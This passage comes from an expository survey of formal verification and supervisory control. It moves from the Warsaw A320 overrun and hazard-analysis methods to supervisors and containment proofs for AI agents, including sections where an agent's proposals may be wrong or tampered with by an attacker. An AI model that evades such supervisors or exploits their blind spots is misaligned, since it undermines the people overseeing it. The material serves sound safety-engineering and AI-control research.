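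Gu and Zhu solve the problem by changing the deployment mechanism to a two-phase rollout. The infrastructure first prepares the release without making it public, and a separate *publish* command, which the supervisor can refuse, then makes it live. If an incident occurs halfway through, the prepared release waits until the freeze ends, or the agent abandons it. This model has 32 states, of which only the two forbidden states are unsafe, and the agent can deploy.

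Gu and Zhu also compare versions of the model with and without an event that ends a freeze. Leaving the event out creates no new safety violations, but an approval that a reviewer grants just before an incident could then remain unused forever. Because they require that every run can still finish, the supervisor blocks the approval step, and the agent never deploys. When they add the event, the agent can deploy.

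The calculation found a consequence that a designer might easily have missed, but only because Gu and Zhu had put incidents into the model. If the model had contained no freezes, the one-phase rollout would have passed.

### The Warsaw overrun of 1993

The same difficulty arose in a real interlock on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the aircraft's braking logic and gives a second-by-second record of the landing.

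After touchdown, an A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so an interlock keeps them shut until it is on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly. The designers defined it through things that sensors can measure:

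- The spoilers extend if the aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or if the wheels on both gears turn faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if the weight compresses both shock absorbers.

It takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber, and the crew had no way to override these conditions.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. When they landed, they had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They touched down banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m from the start of the runway, and within four seconds the crew had selected full reverse thrust. But the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy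 only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains the delay with estimates of the forces. At 149 knots, soon after the first contact, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes. This left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes (6.3 each) needed to compress both shock absorbers. Even if the crew had landed with the wings level, braking would have started about four seconds late. The alternative condition was not met either, because the tyres were *aquaplaning* (sliding on a film of water) and so the wheels did not spin up.

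The sensors correctly reported that the left shock absorber was extended and the wheels were turning too slowly. The interlock met its specification, and the spoilers never deployed in flight. But the logic relied on two indirect signs that the aircraft was on the ground, shock absorber compression and wheel speed, and both failed together in a fast landing on a flooded runway. The accident report mentions no formal proof of the logic, and a proof that the logic met its specification would not have prevented the accident.

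The interlock was only one factor, however. The Main Commission names the crew's decisions as the cause and treats the braking logic as something that limited what they could do. Leyman estimates that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop and that any one of three changes would have kept it on the runway. If the logic had accepted one main gear plus the nose gear, as on the larger A330 and A340, the distance would have been 2,745 m, just inside the runway. Without aquaplaning, it would have been about 2,350 m. At the highest speeds and tailwind that the airline's manual allowed, it would have been 2,225 m.

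The commission recommended that Airbus examine an emergency override. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have let pilots deploy the devices in the air by mistake. The original interlock was designed only to prevent deployment in flight. A fuller specification would also have counted being unable to brake on the runway as a harm, and the designers would then have had to weigh the two risks.

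### Looking for what is missing

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards before they cause accidents. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they go through the components and consider how each could fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis* (FTA), they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" with each quantity in the design. For the press, combining "other than" with "gate position" might lead someone to think of the worker with the bar.

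Nancy Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts from control instead of components. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. They argue that older methods work best when an accident traces back to a broken part, whereas a system with AI in it may cause harm while every part behaves as its designers or its training intended. An STPA analysis has four steps:

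1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which controller sends commands to what and which feedback it gets.
3. For each command, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. The command may not come when the plant needs it, it may come when it is dangerous, it may come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may stop too soon or last too long.
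4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

The *process model*, the controller's representation of the plant's state and behavior, is important in the fourth step. A controller with a wrong process model can issue a harmful command even though nothing has broken. At Warsaw, the process model represented the aircraft as not on the ground for nine seconds while it rolled along the runway.

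Whether STPA would have revealed this in advance depends on what the analysts knew about runways. In the third step, they would identify the unsafe case "spoilers not deployed while the aircraft is on the runway". In the fourth, they would consider how the process model could be wrong at that moment. To work that out, someone would have to think of aquaplaning, or of a fast aircraft whose wings still carry most of its weight.

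*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) examines Amazon's warehouse robots, which carry goods among human workers. The analysis identified nine unsafe control actions and described nine ways they could arise, most of them flaws in the process model rather than hardware failures. In one, workers wear yellow vests that did not appear in the training data, so the robot fails to recognise them as people. In another, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. A model of one robot and one worker has no variable for fleet size, so a proof about that model could not have covered this case. Negri describes the work as in progress, and the proposed tests had not yet taken place.

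The car industry's standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by an inadequate design or specification rather than by a fault. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The unknown hazardous scenarios are the omitted hazards discussed here. Developers search for them with long road trials and varied simulations, and can add each one they find to a model. Since nobody can count the undiscovered scenarios, developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

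### Which method finds the most?

Several studies have compared the methods, with mixed results. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman analysed a car's forward collision avoidance system and found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step. Sulaman and several colleagues later compared FMEA and STPA on the same kind of system and found that they gave similar results. Teikari, who reviewed FTA, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for control systems in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above Functional Hazard Analysis, which examines how each function of a system might fail.

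These results are difficult to combine, partly because the studies measure different things. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), for example, compares STPA with FTA and FMEA by how well they identify software safety requirements, not by how many hazards they find. A larger difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of hazards, so a study can show that one method found a hazard another missed, but not how many hazards both missed. The evidence supports using more than one method, and perhaps slightly favors STPA for systems with a lot of software, but it doesn't justify treating any method's list as complete.

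### Could the model simply allow everything?

Extra behaviour in the model can't make a supervisor unsafe, so designers may be tempted to add as much as possible. With an *over-approximate* model like this, they don't have to predict exactly what will happen.

Letting an event happen at any time in the model is a good way to cover causes the designers didn't foresee. If the designers of the press had modeled the gate as able to open at any moment for any reason, they would have covered the worker with the bar even if they had never thought of him. *Containment Verification* can do the same for the AI's actions because they belong to a fixed set of types that the system's designers wrote.

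No complete list exists of what a car may meet on a street. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that over-approximation has worked well for systems such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. For a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, they expect over-approximation to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. A false alarm is a reported failure that could never happen in the real environment, such as a collision with a pedestrian who appears out of a solid wall.

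The same excess makes a supervisor block actions unnecessarily. If a pedestrian can appear at a distance r in front of the braking car, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × r). This is 10 m/s for 10 m, 5 m/s for 2.5 m, and 1 m/s for 10 cm. If the model lets pedestrians appear at any distance, the supervisor can't allow the car to move at all. To make the supervisor useful, the designers have to exclude some behaviour from the model, and they may exclude something that does happen.

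*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) offers one way to decide what to exclude. It accepts that a faithful model of human drivers may be impossible, and instead has the designer list what those drivers want. The system is then checked only against behaviour that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative would achieve all the same goals and at least one more. In the paper's example, a driverless car must cross an intersection without an accident while the other cars and the traffic lights have their own goals. This rules out many absurd cases, such as drivers who crash for no reason, but it can also rule out real crashes caused by drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. By the asymmetry above, covering less behaviour makes a proof easier to obtain but reduces what it protects against.

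Seshia and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that it may be impossible even to say which variables the model of a busy street should contain. Over-approximation lets the listed variables change in any way, but it doesn't add variables to the list, so d and v will never describe the lorry behind the car, however much they vary. It doesn't add anything to the forbidden set either, so the car that stops on the railway crossing still counts as safe. Seshia and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions about the environment explicitly and choosing ones that the system can monitor while it runs. That would help with pedestrians if the car has a sensor that can detect them, but a monitor can track only the quantities that its designers thought to include.

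## Faults found in systems that had been proved correct

Nobody had formally proved the radar at Thule or the braking logic at Warsaw correct. Researchers have also looked for faults in systems that had been proved correct or exhaustively checked. They found faults mostly in the choice of what to prove and in the software around the proved part, and few in the reasoning itself.

### The trusted base and the vacuous proof

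The trusted base is everything that must be right but has not been proved. It includes the plant model, the forbidden states, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware, as well as the code that connects the verified program to the outside world, which is easy to overlook. In *Containment Verification*, the verified program receives actions of a few fixed types, so an unverified parser must first turn the language model's text into an action. The formal model also leaves out timing, simultaneous operations and hardware faults. The paper notes that the proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, leaves out hardware faults too.

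A proof can be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other or because it concerns an event that never occurs in the model. In the first model of the factory press, nobody can force the gate open, so we can prove that "whenever someone forces the gate, the press stops within a tenth of a second" even if the press has no mechanism for stopping when the gate is forced. A statement about every case is true when there are no cases.

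A proof is also vacuous if its assumptions exclude the dangerous cases, for example if they rule out anyone ever forcing the gate. A proof checker will accept such a proof just as it would accept a useful one.

### A faulty supervisor with a valid proof

The problem with the press is easy to see because the assumption is a single sentence about gates. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each assumption looks reasonable. Differential dynamic logic is a language for describing systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs in it.

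The example is a car with position x and speed v that must not pass a stationary obstacle at position c. The model repeats four steps:

1. The environment chooses c. It may pick any position that leaves the car room to stop, so c − x ≥ v²/(2b), where b is the car's ordinary braking.
2. The driving software requests an acceleration of at most a, or braking of at most b.
3. The supervisor approves the request if c − x ≥ vT + aT²/2, where T is the time until its next check. Otherwise it brakes, harder than b.
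4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

Step 1 is there to rule out obstacles that, like the pedestrian, appear too close for any supervisor to stop the car in time.

The fault is in step 3. The expression vT + aT²/2 is the distance the car covers by the next check at full acceleration. The supervisor therefore ensures that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next check, but it leaves out the distance the car will then need to stop.

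Suppose T = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s², and the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle. The software requests 1.8 m/s². The supervisor calculates 0 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 m, which is no more than the distance available, and approves the request. One second later, the car has covered 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s with 0.1 m left. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(1.8² − 2 × 3 × 0.1) ≈ 1.6 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

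Yet KeYmaera X accepts a proof that the car never passes the obstacle. The proof has two cases:

- If the supervisor approves the request, the car covers at most vT + aT²/2 and can't pass the obstacle in this round.
- If the supervisor brakes, step 1 has already ensured that there is room to stop.

Either way, x ≤ c at the end of the round, and the next round begins.

The collision disappears because step 1 applies again in the next round. The car is now at 0.9 m and needs 0.54 m to stop, so the obstacle must be at 1.44 m or beyond. If the obstacle stays at 1 m, it violates the assumption, and the logic discards that run. In every remaining run, the supposedly stationary obstacle jumps forward by at least 44 cm.

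The assumption was meant to exclude situations that no supervisor could handle. But it also excludes situations that this supervisor got the car into.

### Repairing the proof

The proof relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is x ≤ c. To prevent the error, Selvaraj and colleagues add the condition that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the environment must be free to leave the obstacle where it is or move it farther away.

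The invariant x ≤ c fails this condition. With the car at 0.9 m and the obstacle at 1 m, the invariant holds, but step 1 doesn't allow the obstacle to stay. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x), which means that the car can still stop in time, satisfies the condition. But the faulty supervisor lets the car reach a state where it needs 0.54 m to stop and has 0.1 m left. The supervisor therefore doesn't preserve the stronger invariant, and the proof now correctly fails.

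A correct supervisor adds the stopping distance to its check:

c − x ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For the car at rest, the right-hand side is 1 + 2²/6 ≈ 1.67 m, so the supervisor does not let the car move off when the obstacle is 1 m away. KeYmaera X can prove this version safe with the stronger invariant.

The original proof method can prove the system safe with either the correct supervisor or the weaker, faulty one, so nobody could tell the two apart from the result alone.

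### A supervisor that has nothing to do

In a second example, Selvaraj and colleagues keep the faulty supervisor but assume that the driving software never lets the car travel farther in one period T than its current braking distance, v²/(2b). Step 1 already places the obstacle at least that far away, so the car can't pass it in any round, whatever the supervisor does. KeYmaera X again accepts the proof.

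Under this assumption, a car at rest is not allowed to move, because its braking distance is zero. The model starts with the car at rest, so the car never moves.

Engineers often guard against contradictory assumptions by proving that at least one run exists and meets the requirement. This model passes that check because it includes a run in which the car stays parked and hits nothing. A better test is to delete the supervisor from the model and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it is not evidence that the supervisor works.

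Deleting the supervisor would not reveal the fault in the first example. Without a supervisor, a car at rest 0.5 m from the obstacle could accelerate at 1.8 m/s² and travel 0.9 m, so the proof would fail. That failure would show only that the supervisor prevents some collisions. Each error needs its own test, and the corrected model passes both.

Selvaraj and colleagues wrote the faulty models to demonstrate these errors, using a realistic controller for automated driving. The examples show that such errors can pass a sound proof checker, but not how often this happens in industry.

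### Vacuity checks and mutation tests

Deleting the supervisor is an extreme form of *mutation test*, in which engineers damage part of a design on purpose and expect the proof to fail. In a *vacuity check*, they similarly remove most of the content of a specification or proof. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on that content.

*Containment Verification* uses both on specifications written by language models. Its software takes the code of an agent's workflow, has language models write the specification, the operational model and the proof, and passes the result to Dafny. Before the final attempt, the result must pass three checks:

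- Dafny must be able to read it and find its types consistent within 30 seconds.
- In the vacuity check, the software reduces the main invariant to a basic condition of well-formedness and empties the supporting lemmas. Dafny must reject this version.
- In the mutation test, a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

The researchers also worried that a language model that can read the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which the code would satisfy whether or not it was safe. They therefore hid the code from the step that writes the safety property. That step receives only a description of the interface and a template with fields for the facts that safety rules usually mention.

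To see whether access to the code made a difference, they ran the software on each of two workflows twice, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. The first workflow was an agent that reads files, and the template suited it. Its two specifications differed only slightly. For example, the one written with access to the code had an extra clause about the history of events and comments that cited lines of the source. Neither specification merely described the code.

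The second workflow was an agent that retrieves documents to help it answer questions. The template had no field for what this agent does. When the language model was not given the code, it used an existing field as a stand-in, so the safety rule had something to apply to. With the code, it left that field empty because the field didn't fit the agent. The rule was then true in every reachable state, because the field never contained anything that could break it.

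For example, a rule might require every file on a list to be in a permitted folder. If the model never adds a file to the list, the rule holds no matter what the agent reads.

All four runs passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every proof. The vacuity check and the mutation test missed the empty rule because they detect weaknesses in the main invariant, and the rule was one of the conclusions drawn from it. The paper proposes a further check that every safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

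One empty rule in four runs is too little evidence to estimate how common the problem is, and it doesn't show that hiding the code is enough. A person still has to decide whether the stand-in field represents what the agent does.

Even a perfect set of mutation tests would not reveal omitted hazards, because engineers can only alter what is in the model. In the press example, the containment proof fails if we delete either the rule that keeps the gate locked while the press is running or the rule that prevents the press from starting with the gate open. The proof should fail in both cases, so the model passes both tests even though it omits the worker with a bar.

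### Robot supervisors that make their own assumptions false

The faulty car supervisor relied on an assumption that its own decisions had made false. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in automatically generated supervisors. Their software uses a description of a robot's abilities and task to generate a supervisor, which chooses the robot's next action whenever the last one succeeds or fails.

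As with shields, the calculation treats the problem as a game against the environment. A specification is *realizable* if some supervisor meets its guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions. The supervisor can therefore win either by doing the task or by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions.

The researchers needed an assumption about failure, because a robot whose every move fails can't deliver anything. They compared two approaches. In one, called Fair-Outcome, the designer assumes that actions the robot keeps attempting will eventually succeed. In the version that caused trouble, each action has a "pending" flag that goes on when the robot starts the action and can go off only when the action succeeds. The designer assumes that, infinitely often, the flag is off or the action succeeds.

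But an action can succeed only if the robot attempts it. If a move fails and the supervisor never orders another, the flag stays on and success never comes, so the assumption is false. The supervisor has to complete the task only when the assumption is true, so it wins the game without completing the task.

This happened in a simulated task in which a robot had to take butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. The researchers found a loop of three states in one of the supervisors, in which the robot repeatedly tries to put an object down but never moves to another place. The loop has no exit, so the robot never finishes the task.

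They generated supervisors for this task from 44 versions of the specification, using two encodings of the actions and 22 variable orders. All 44 specifications were realizable, and every supervisor contained a trap of this kind, a region from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. The same fault appeared in a version of the task with doors and in a model of a quadcopter. However, supervisors generated in the same way for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle had no traps.

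Conner and colleagues also tried the obvious repair of requiring the supervisor to retry pending actions. For the delivery task, the calculation returned the same supervisor, with the same trap, because the new requirement also stops applying once the assumption is false.

An audit program detected the traps by exploring every state of the finished supervisor and looking for loops with no route to the goal. It stopped every supervisor that contained a trap before the software could turn it into an executable controller. A second program examines the specification before any supervisor exists and checks whether a supervisor could make the assumptions false. It raised a warning for every specification that led to a trap, but also for several whose supervisors passed the audit.

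The other approach, System-Goal, does not assume that actions succeed. It requires the supervisor to reach the goal unless failures keep occurring. Every supervisor that the software generated in this way passed the audit, and two of them controlled a real quadcopter on more than a dozen flights. Several times the drone briefly lost its position signal and abandoned its planned path, so the supervisor landed it. Passing the audit shows that the robot can always still reach the goal, but does not guarantee that it eventually will.

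None of these traps violates a containment property. Even after the supervisor has stopped pursuing the task, it must still follow its safety rules as long as the environment follows its own. A robot stuck in such a loop is useless, like a press that never starts. The car example is more serious because the safety claim itself depended on the false assumption, and the result was a collision.

### Payment software with a shared misunderstanding

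*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) shows what can go wrong outside the part of a system that was checked. Dubray examined the payment software of his own restaurant using *model checking*, in which a computer visits every reachable state of a model and tests each one against the required properties. For a finite model, this is as conclusive as a proof.

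The software has to keep the till and the card terminal in agreement with the records of Finix, the payment processor. The till can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it polls Finix every two seconds for updates. Among other things, the software must never lose track of a successful charge or treat a sale as cancelled when the customer has paid.

Dubray first included the failures the code was designed to handle, such as lost requests, lost replies, and a customer tapping a card just as the staff cancel the sale. All the properties he checked held in every reachable state. He then added five more kinds of failure, one at a time, and each violated a property. In total, the audit found seven gaps, all in the handling of failures.

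The most serious gap can occur even when all the equipment works. A staff member cancels a sale while the payment request is still on its way to Finix, so there is no payment to cancel yet. Finix then creates the payment, and the customer taps the card. The customer has paid, but the till shows the sale as cancelled, and the software has no record it could use to find the payment later.

Dubray reproduced three of the gaps by running the real code. In one run, the software recorded a $16.80 charge for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. But he ran the code against an *emulator*, a program that imitates Finix. The emulator came from the same project as the payment software and was based on the same understanding of how Finix behaves.

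Dubray then ran one experiment on Finix's sandbox, a test version of the service. The till labels each payment request with a key so that it can repeat a request without charging the customer twice. When he sent the same key again, Finix rejected the duplicate and identified the existing payment in a link and in the text of the error message. The till's code looked for that information in a separate field, which the reply did not contain.

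As a result, all the code for recovering from duplicate requests was unreachable with the real service. The tests had not revealed this because the emulator supplied the missing field. The model had the same error as the emulator, so checking more of its states would not have revealed the problem either.

The practical effect was limited. The till treated the reply as a general error and kept a note of the payment for later recovery. A successful payment might therefore wait for verification instead of being recorded at once, and a last-resort cancellation might interrupt an unrelated request on the terminal. One of the seven gaps could not occur with the real service, because it was in the unreachable code.

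Dubray calls this a *correlated oracle*. An oracle is whatever decides whether a test result is correct, and here it contained the same mistake as the code it was checking. His audit has a similar weakness, because Anthropic's Claude language models both wrote the payment code and audited it. Most of the findings are unfavourable to his own software, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but the code and its auditors could still share other misunderstandings. The sandbox test also covered only one version of the service and a payment made without a physical card.

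### How well the checked parts held up

Exhaustive checking was very useful in the payment study. It found no violations in the core of the protocol under the failures the protocol was built for, including races between a customer and a cashier that would be hard to test by hand. Dubray's first patch removed every original counterexample, but rechecking showed that the software could still record a partial payment before rejecting it. After a second patch, all the checked properties held across 376 states with all five additional failures enabled at once.

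Some harms appeared only when Dubray enlarged the model. The original model covered a single attempt to pay, so it could not represent charging a customer twice. When he added a second attempt, the checker found a double charge. It happens when the till wrongly reports a payment as declined while it is still active, the customer taps the card, and the staff try again. In another extension, a crash at the wrong moment could leave a charge unrecorded. Dubray accepted that risk because staff are always present and can sort out a missing payment by hand.

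The proof tools' results were correct in the other studies too. KeYmaera X correctly showed that the modelled car never passes the obstacle, Dafny that the rule about the empty field always holds, and the robot software that its supervisors met their specifications. These cases give no grounds for doubting a proof checker's logic. But they don't show how rare faults in proved systems are, since the researchers chose their examples to study particular weaknesses.

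No checker could have caught one mistake in the payment study. An early version of the first patch refunded partial payments automatically. The till cannot restrict which employees issue refunds, so the patch would in effect have let any of them do so. Dubray noticed the problem because he owns the restaurant, and he left refunds to be made by hand through Finix's website, which has separate logins.

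## When sensors misreport the state

The restaurant's till cannot read the payment processor's records directly, so it determines from replies whether a customer has paid. Most supervisors also receive information about the state indirectly. Sensors measure the plant's *true state*, x, and software uses the measurements to compute an *estimate*, x̂. The supervisor acts on x̂, but any harm depends on x. The proof for the braking car assumes that the supervisor receives the exact distance and speed, so it treats x̂ and x as identical.

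### How an estimate can be wrong

Estimates go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies:

- *Noise* scatters the readings around the true value. With an obstacle at 40 m, a noisy sensor might report 42, 38 and 41 m. Averaging many readings reduces the error.
- *Bias* is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. Averaging doesn't reduce it.
- *Dropout* means that no reading arrives, so the supervisor has to rely on an earlier one.
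- *Misclassification* happens when the sensor detects something and the software assigns it to the wrong category, as happened with the moon at Thule.
- An *unmeasured quantity* is one that no sensor reports, so the designers have to infer it from others, as they did with "on the ground" for the A320 at Warsaw.

Noise mostly makes the braking car stop too early. The supervisor brakes as soon as one reading falls to the threshold and doesn't release the brakes until the car stops. With many noisy readings, one that is too low will probably trigger the brakes before the car actually reaches the threshold.

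Bias can be more dangerous. Suppose the distance sensor always reads 5 m too far. At 20 m/s, the supervisor brakes at a reported 40 m, when the obstacle is really 35 m away. The car hits it at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35) = √50 ≈ 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h. Throughout the braking, the supervisor calculates h = 0, which matches the proof, while the true value is −5 m. Its records contain no sign of a problem before the impact, because even at that moment the sensor reports 5 m, just enough distance to stop from 7.1 m/s.

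Whether a sensor error is dangerous depends on its direction. If a distance sensor reads 5 m too short, the car stops 5 m before the obstacle, which is inconvenient but safe. A speed reading is dangerous when it is too low. If the speedometer shows 19 m/s when the car is doing 20, the supervisor brakes only when the obstacle is 19²/10 = 36.1 m away, and the car hits it at √(400 − 361) ≈ 6.2 m/s.

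### Histories that look the same

The Ramadge–Wonham framework models a missing sensor as an *unobservable* event, which can happen in the plant without the supervisor detecting it. Erasing the unobservable events from an event sequence s leaves P(s). *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) defines a supervisor as a function from P(s), rather than s, to the set of permitted events. The supervisor's decisions can therefore depend only on what *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) calls the *uncertainty set*, every state the plant might be in given the observations so far.

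Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a supervisor with such limited information can meet a specification K. K must be controllable, as before, and it must also be *observable*. This means that for any two sequences s and s′ in pre(K) and any event σ that the supervisor can block:

if P(s) = P(s′), sσ ∈ pre(K) and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ pre(K).

Suppose two acceptable histories give the supervisor the same observations. If an event is acceptable after one and possible after the other, it must be acceptable after both. Otherwise the supervisor would have to permit the event after one history and block it after the other, with no way to distinguish them.

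The factory press fails this test if its gate has no sensor. The supervisor can still lock and unlock the gate, but it can't detect whether the operator has opened it. The empty history and the history "open-gate" therefore look the same to the supervisor. *Start* is acceptable after the empty history and forbidden after "open-gate", so the specification isn't observable.

Two safe supervisors remain. One keeps the gate locked permanently and lets the press run, and the other leaves the gate unlocked and never starts the press. Each permits something the other forbids, but a supervisor that permitted both would be unsafe because the operator could open the gate unnoticed and then start the press. The press therefore has no single most permissive safe supervisor, although it would have one with full information.

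This difficulty is general. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain that two observable specifications may combine into one that isn't observable, so K may have no largest observable part. They propose a stricter condition, *relative observability*, which compares look-alike histories across a fixed larger set of behaviour, not only within the part of K under test. Under this condition, a largest solution always exists. But if the larger set is everything that a fully informed supervisor would allow the press to do, the largest solution is never to start the press.

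An algorithm can check whether a finite specification is observable. According to lecture notes by Schmidt, its complexity is proportional to |Y|²|X|, where Y and X are the state sets of the automata for the specification and the plant. Designers can therefore find out that a plant needs another sensor before they build anything. However, the list of observable events is part of the plant model. If the model lists "open-gate" as observable but the switch on the gate is broken, the specification passes the check and the supervisor still starts the press with the gate open.

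### Two states with no common safe action

In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, missing information makes a supervisor more restrictive but not necessarily unsafe. As long as the model is in the set W from the fixed-point calculation, the supervisor can stay safe by blocking every controllable event. This assumes that refusing to act is safe. A moving car doesn't have that option, because continuing at the same speed is also an action.

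Suppose a car's forward camera produces the same picture in two situations. In one, a concrete block lies on the road, and the car must brake to avoid hitting it. In the other, the object is an empty cardboard box, and the car must drive on because a lorry is following too closely to stop. A supervisor that relies only on this picture must take the same action in both situations, so it cannot be safe in both.

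Choosing at random doesn't help. If the supervisor brakes with probability p, it fails with probability p when the object is a box and 1 − p when it is a block, and at least one of these is ½ or more. A faster computer or a better program can't help either, because the picture doesn't show whether the object is a box or a block. The designers could add a sensor that distinguishes blocks from boxes, or make the car drive slowly enough, and far enough from other vehicles, that gentle braking is safe in both situations.

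When more than two states look alike, checking that each pair shares a safe action isn't enough. Suppose the safe actions in three such states are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Every pair has a safe action in common, but no action is safe in all three.

### When an AI agent's proposal reveals the state

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove the general result for the software around AI agents. At each step, the supervisor receives an observation y and the agent's proposal a, then chooses an intervention, such as accepting, rewriting or delaying the proposal. Let C be the set of states the supervisor must keep the system in. For each state x in C, let S(x, a) be the set of available interventions that keep the system in C whatever disturbance follows. A supervisor without memory can keep the system in C if and only if, for every pair (y, a) that can occur, a single intervention belongs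 to S(x, a) for every state x in which that pair is possible.

If a supervisor succeeds, its choice for (y, a) must be safe in every state compatible with that pair, so that choice belongs to all the sets. Conversely, if the sets always have an element in common, a supervisor that chooses such an element at each step keeps the state in C.

A supervisor with memory can rule out some states by keeping track of what has already happened, and the same test then applies to those that remain possible. This can be computationally demanding, because a model with N states has up to 2^N − 1 non-empty sets of possible states. That is more than a billion for a model with 30 states, the size of Gu and Zhu's release agent.

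The agent's proposal can provide information the supervisor lacks. Suppose a service runs on either server A or server B, and the supervisor can't tell which. Sending an update to the wrong server is unsafe, and so is delaying the update. Before the agent proposes anything, no intervention is safe in both states. But the agent has read a message that names the active server. If it proposes an update for A only when A is active, and one for B only when B is active, each proposal leaves just one possible state, and the supervisor can safely accept the proposal. Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the proposal can never make a safe choice harder to find. When no safe choice existed before, seeing the proposal creates one if, for each proposal, some intervention is safe in all the states that remain possible.

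This gain depends on the assumption that the AI's proposal matches the actual state. If the agent misreads the message, or an attacker has tampered with it, the agent may propose an update for A while B is active. *Containment Verification* avoids such assumptions by covering every action the AI could emit. A supervisor designed this way can't treat the proposal as evidence about the state, because any proposal could occur in any state. In the server example, it would have no safe intervention.

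Another of Zhong and Zhu's theorems shows how much a designer can lose by leaving the agent's history out of the model. Their example has two safe states, 0 and 1, and an agent whose history determines which of two proposals it always makes. One proposal is safe only in state 0 and the other only in state 1. With a model that includes the history, the designer can certify the two safe combinations of state and proposal. A simpler model lists only the proposals that might occur in each state. Both proposals then appear in both states, and since one of them is always unsafe, the designer can't certify either state. The simpler model covers every possible proposal, but it also includes combinations that never occur, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation.

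Zhong and Zhu also tested supervisors on tasks of two, four or six updates, with proposals from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 models. Only one of two servers was valid at any moment, and the supervisor could send an update to either server or hold it. Each version of the supervisor ran on the same 450 sequences of proposals. In 22 of them, the language model made a proposal outside the permitted set, so the comparison covers the other 428:

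- With full information, the supervisor completed all 428 tasks without a violation.
- Without information about which server was valid, holding was the only action that was safe in both states. The supervisor completed no tasks and caused no violations. In a separate check that forced it to pick a server, it was wrong in half the cases.
- In a third version, the supervisor knew the valid server but received the same acknowledgement whether or not the server had made the update. It completed 410 tasks but couldn't verify any of them. Repeating an update might have applied it twice, and moving on might have left it undone.

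The researchers programmed each version to behave as the theory recommends, so these counts mainly confirm that the test system matched the model. They don't measure how often real agents encounter look-alike states. The language models never received information about the servers, so their proposals contained no evidence about which server was valid, and the researchers didn't test the theorem about learning from proposals.

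### Barrier functions with measurement error

For continuous systems, an estimate is usually somewhat wrong rather than completely uninformative, and engineers can sometimes allow for the error. When the supervisor applies a control u in state x, the barrier function h changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where F(x) comes from the system's own motion and G(x)u from the control. In these terms, the barrier condition is

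F(x) + G(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

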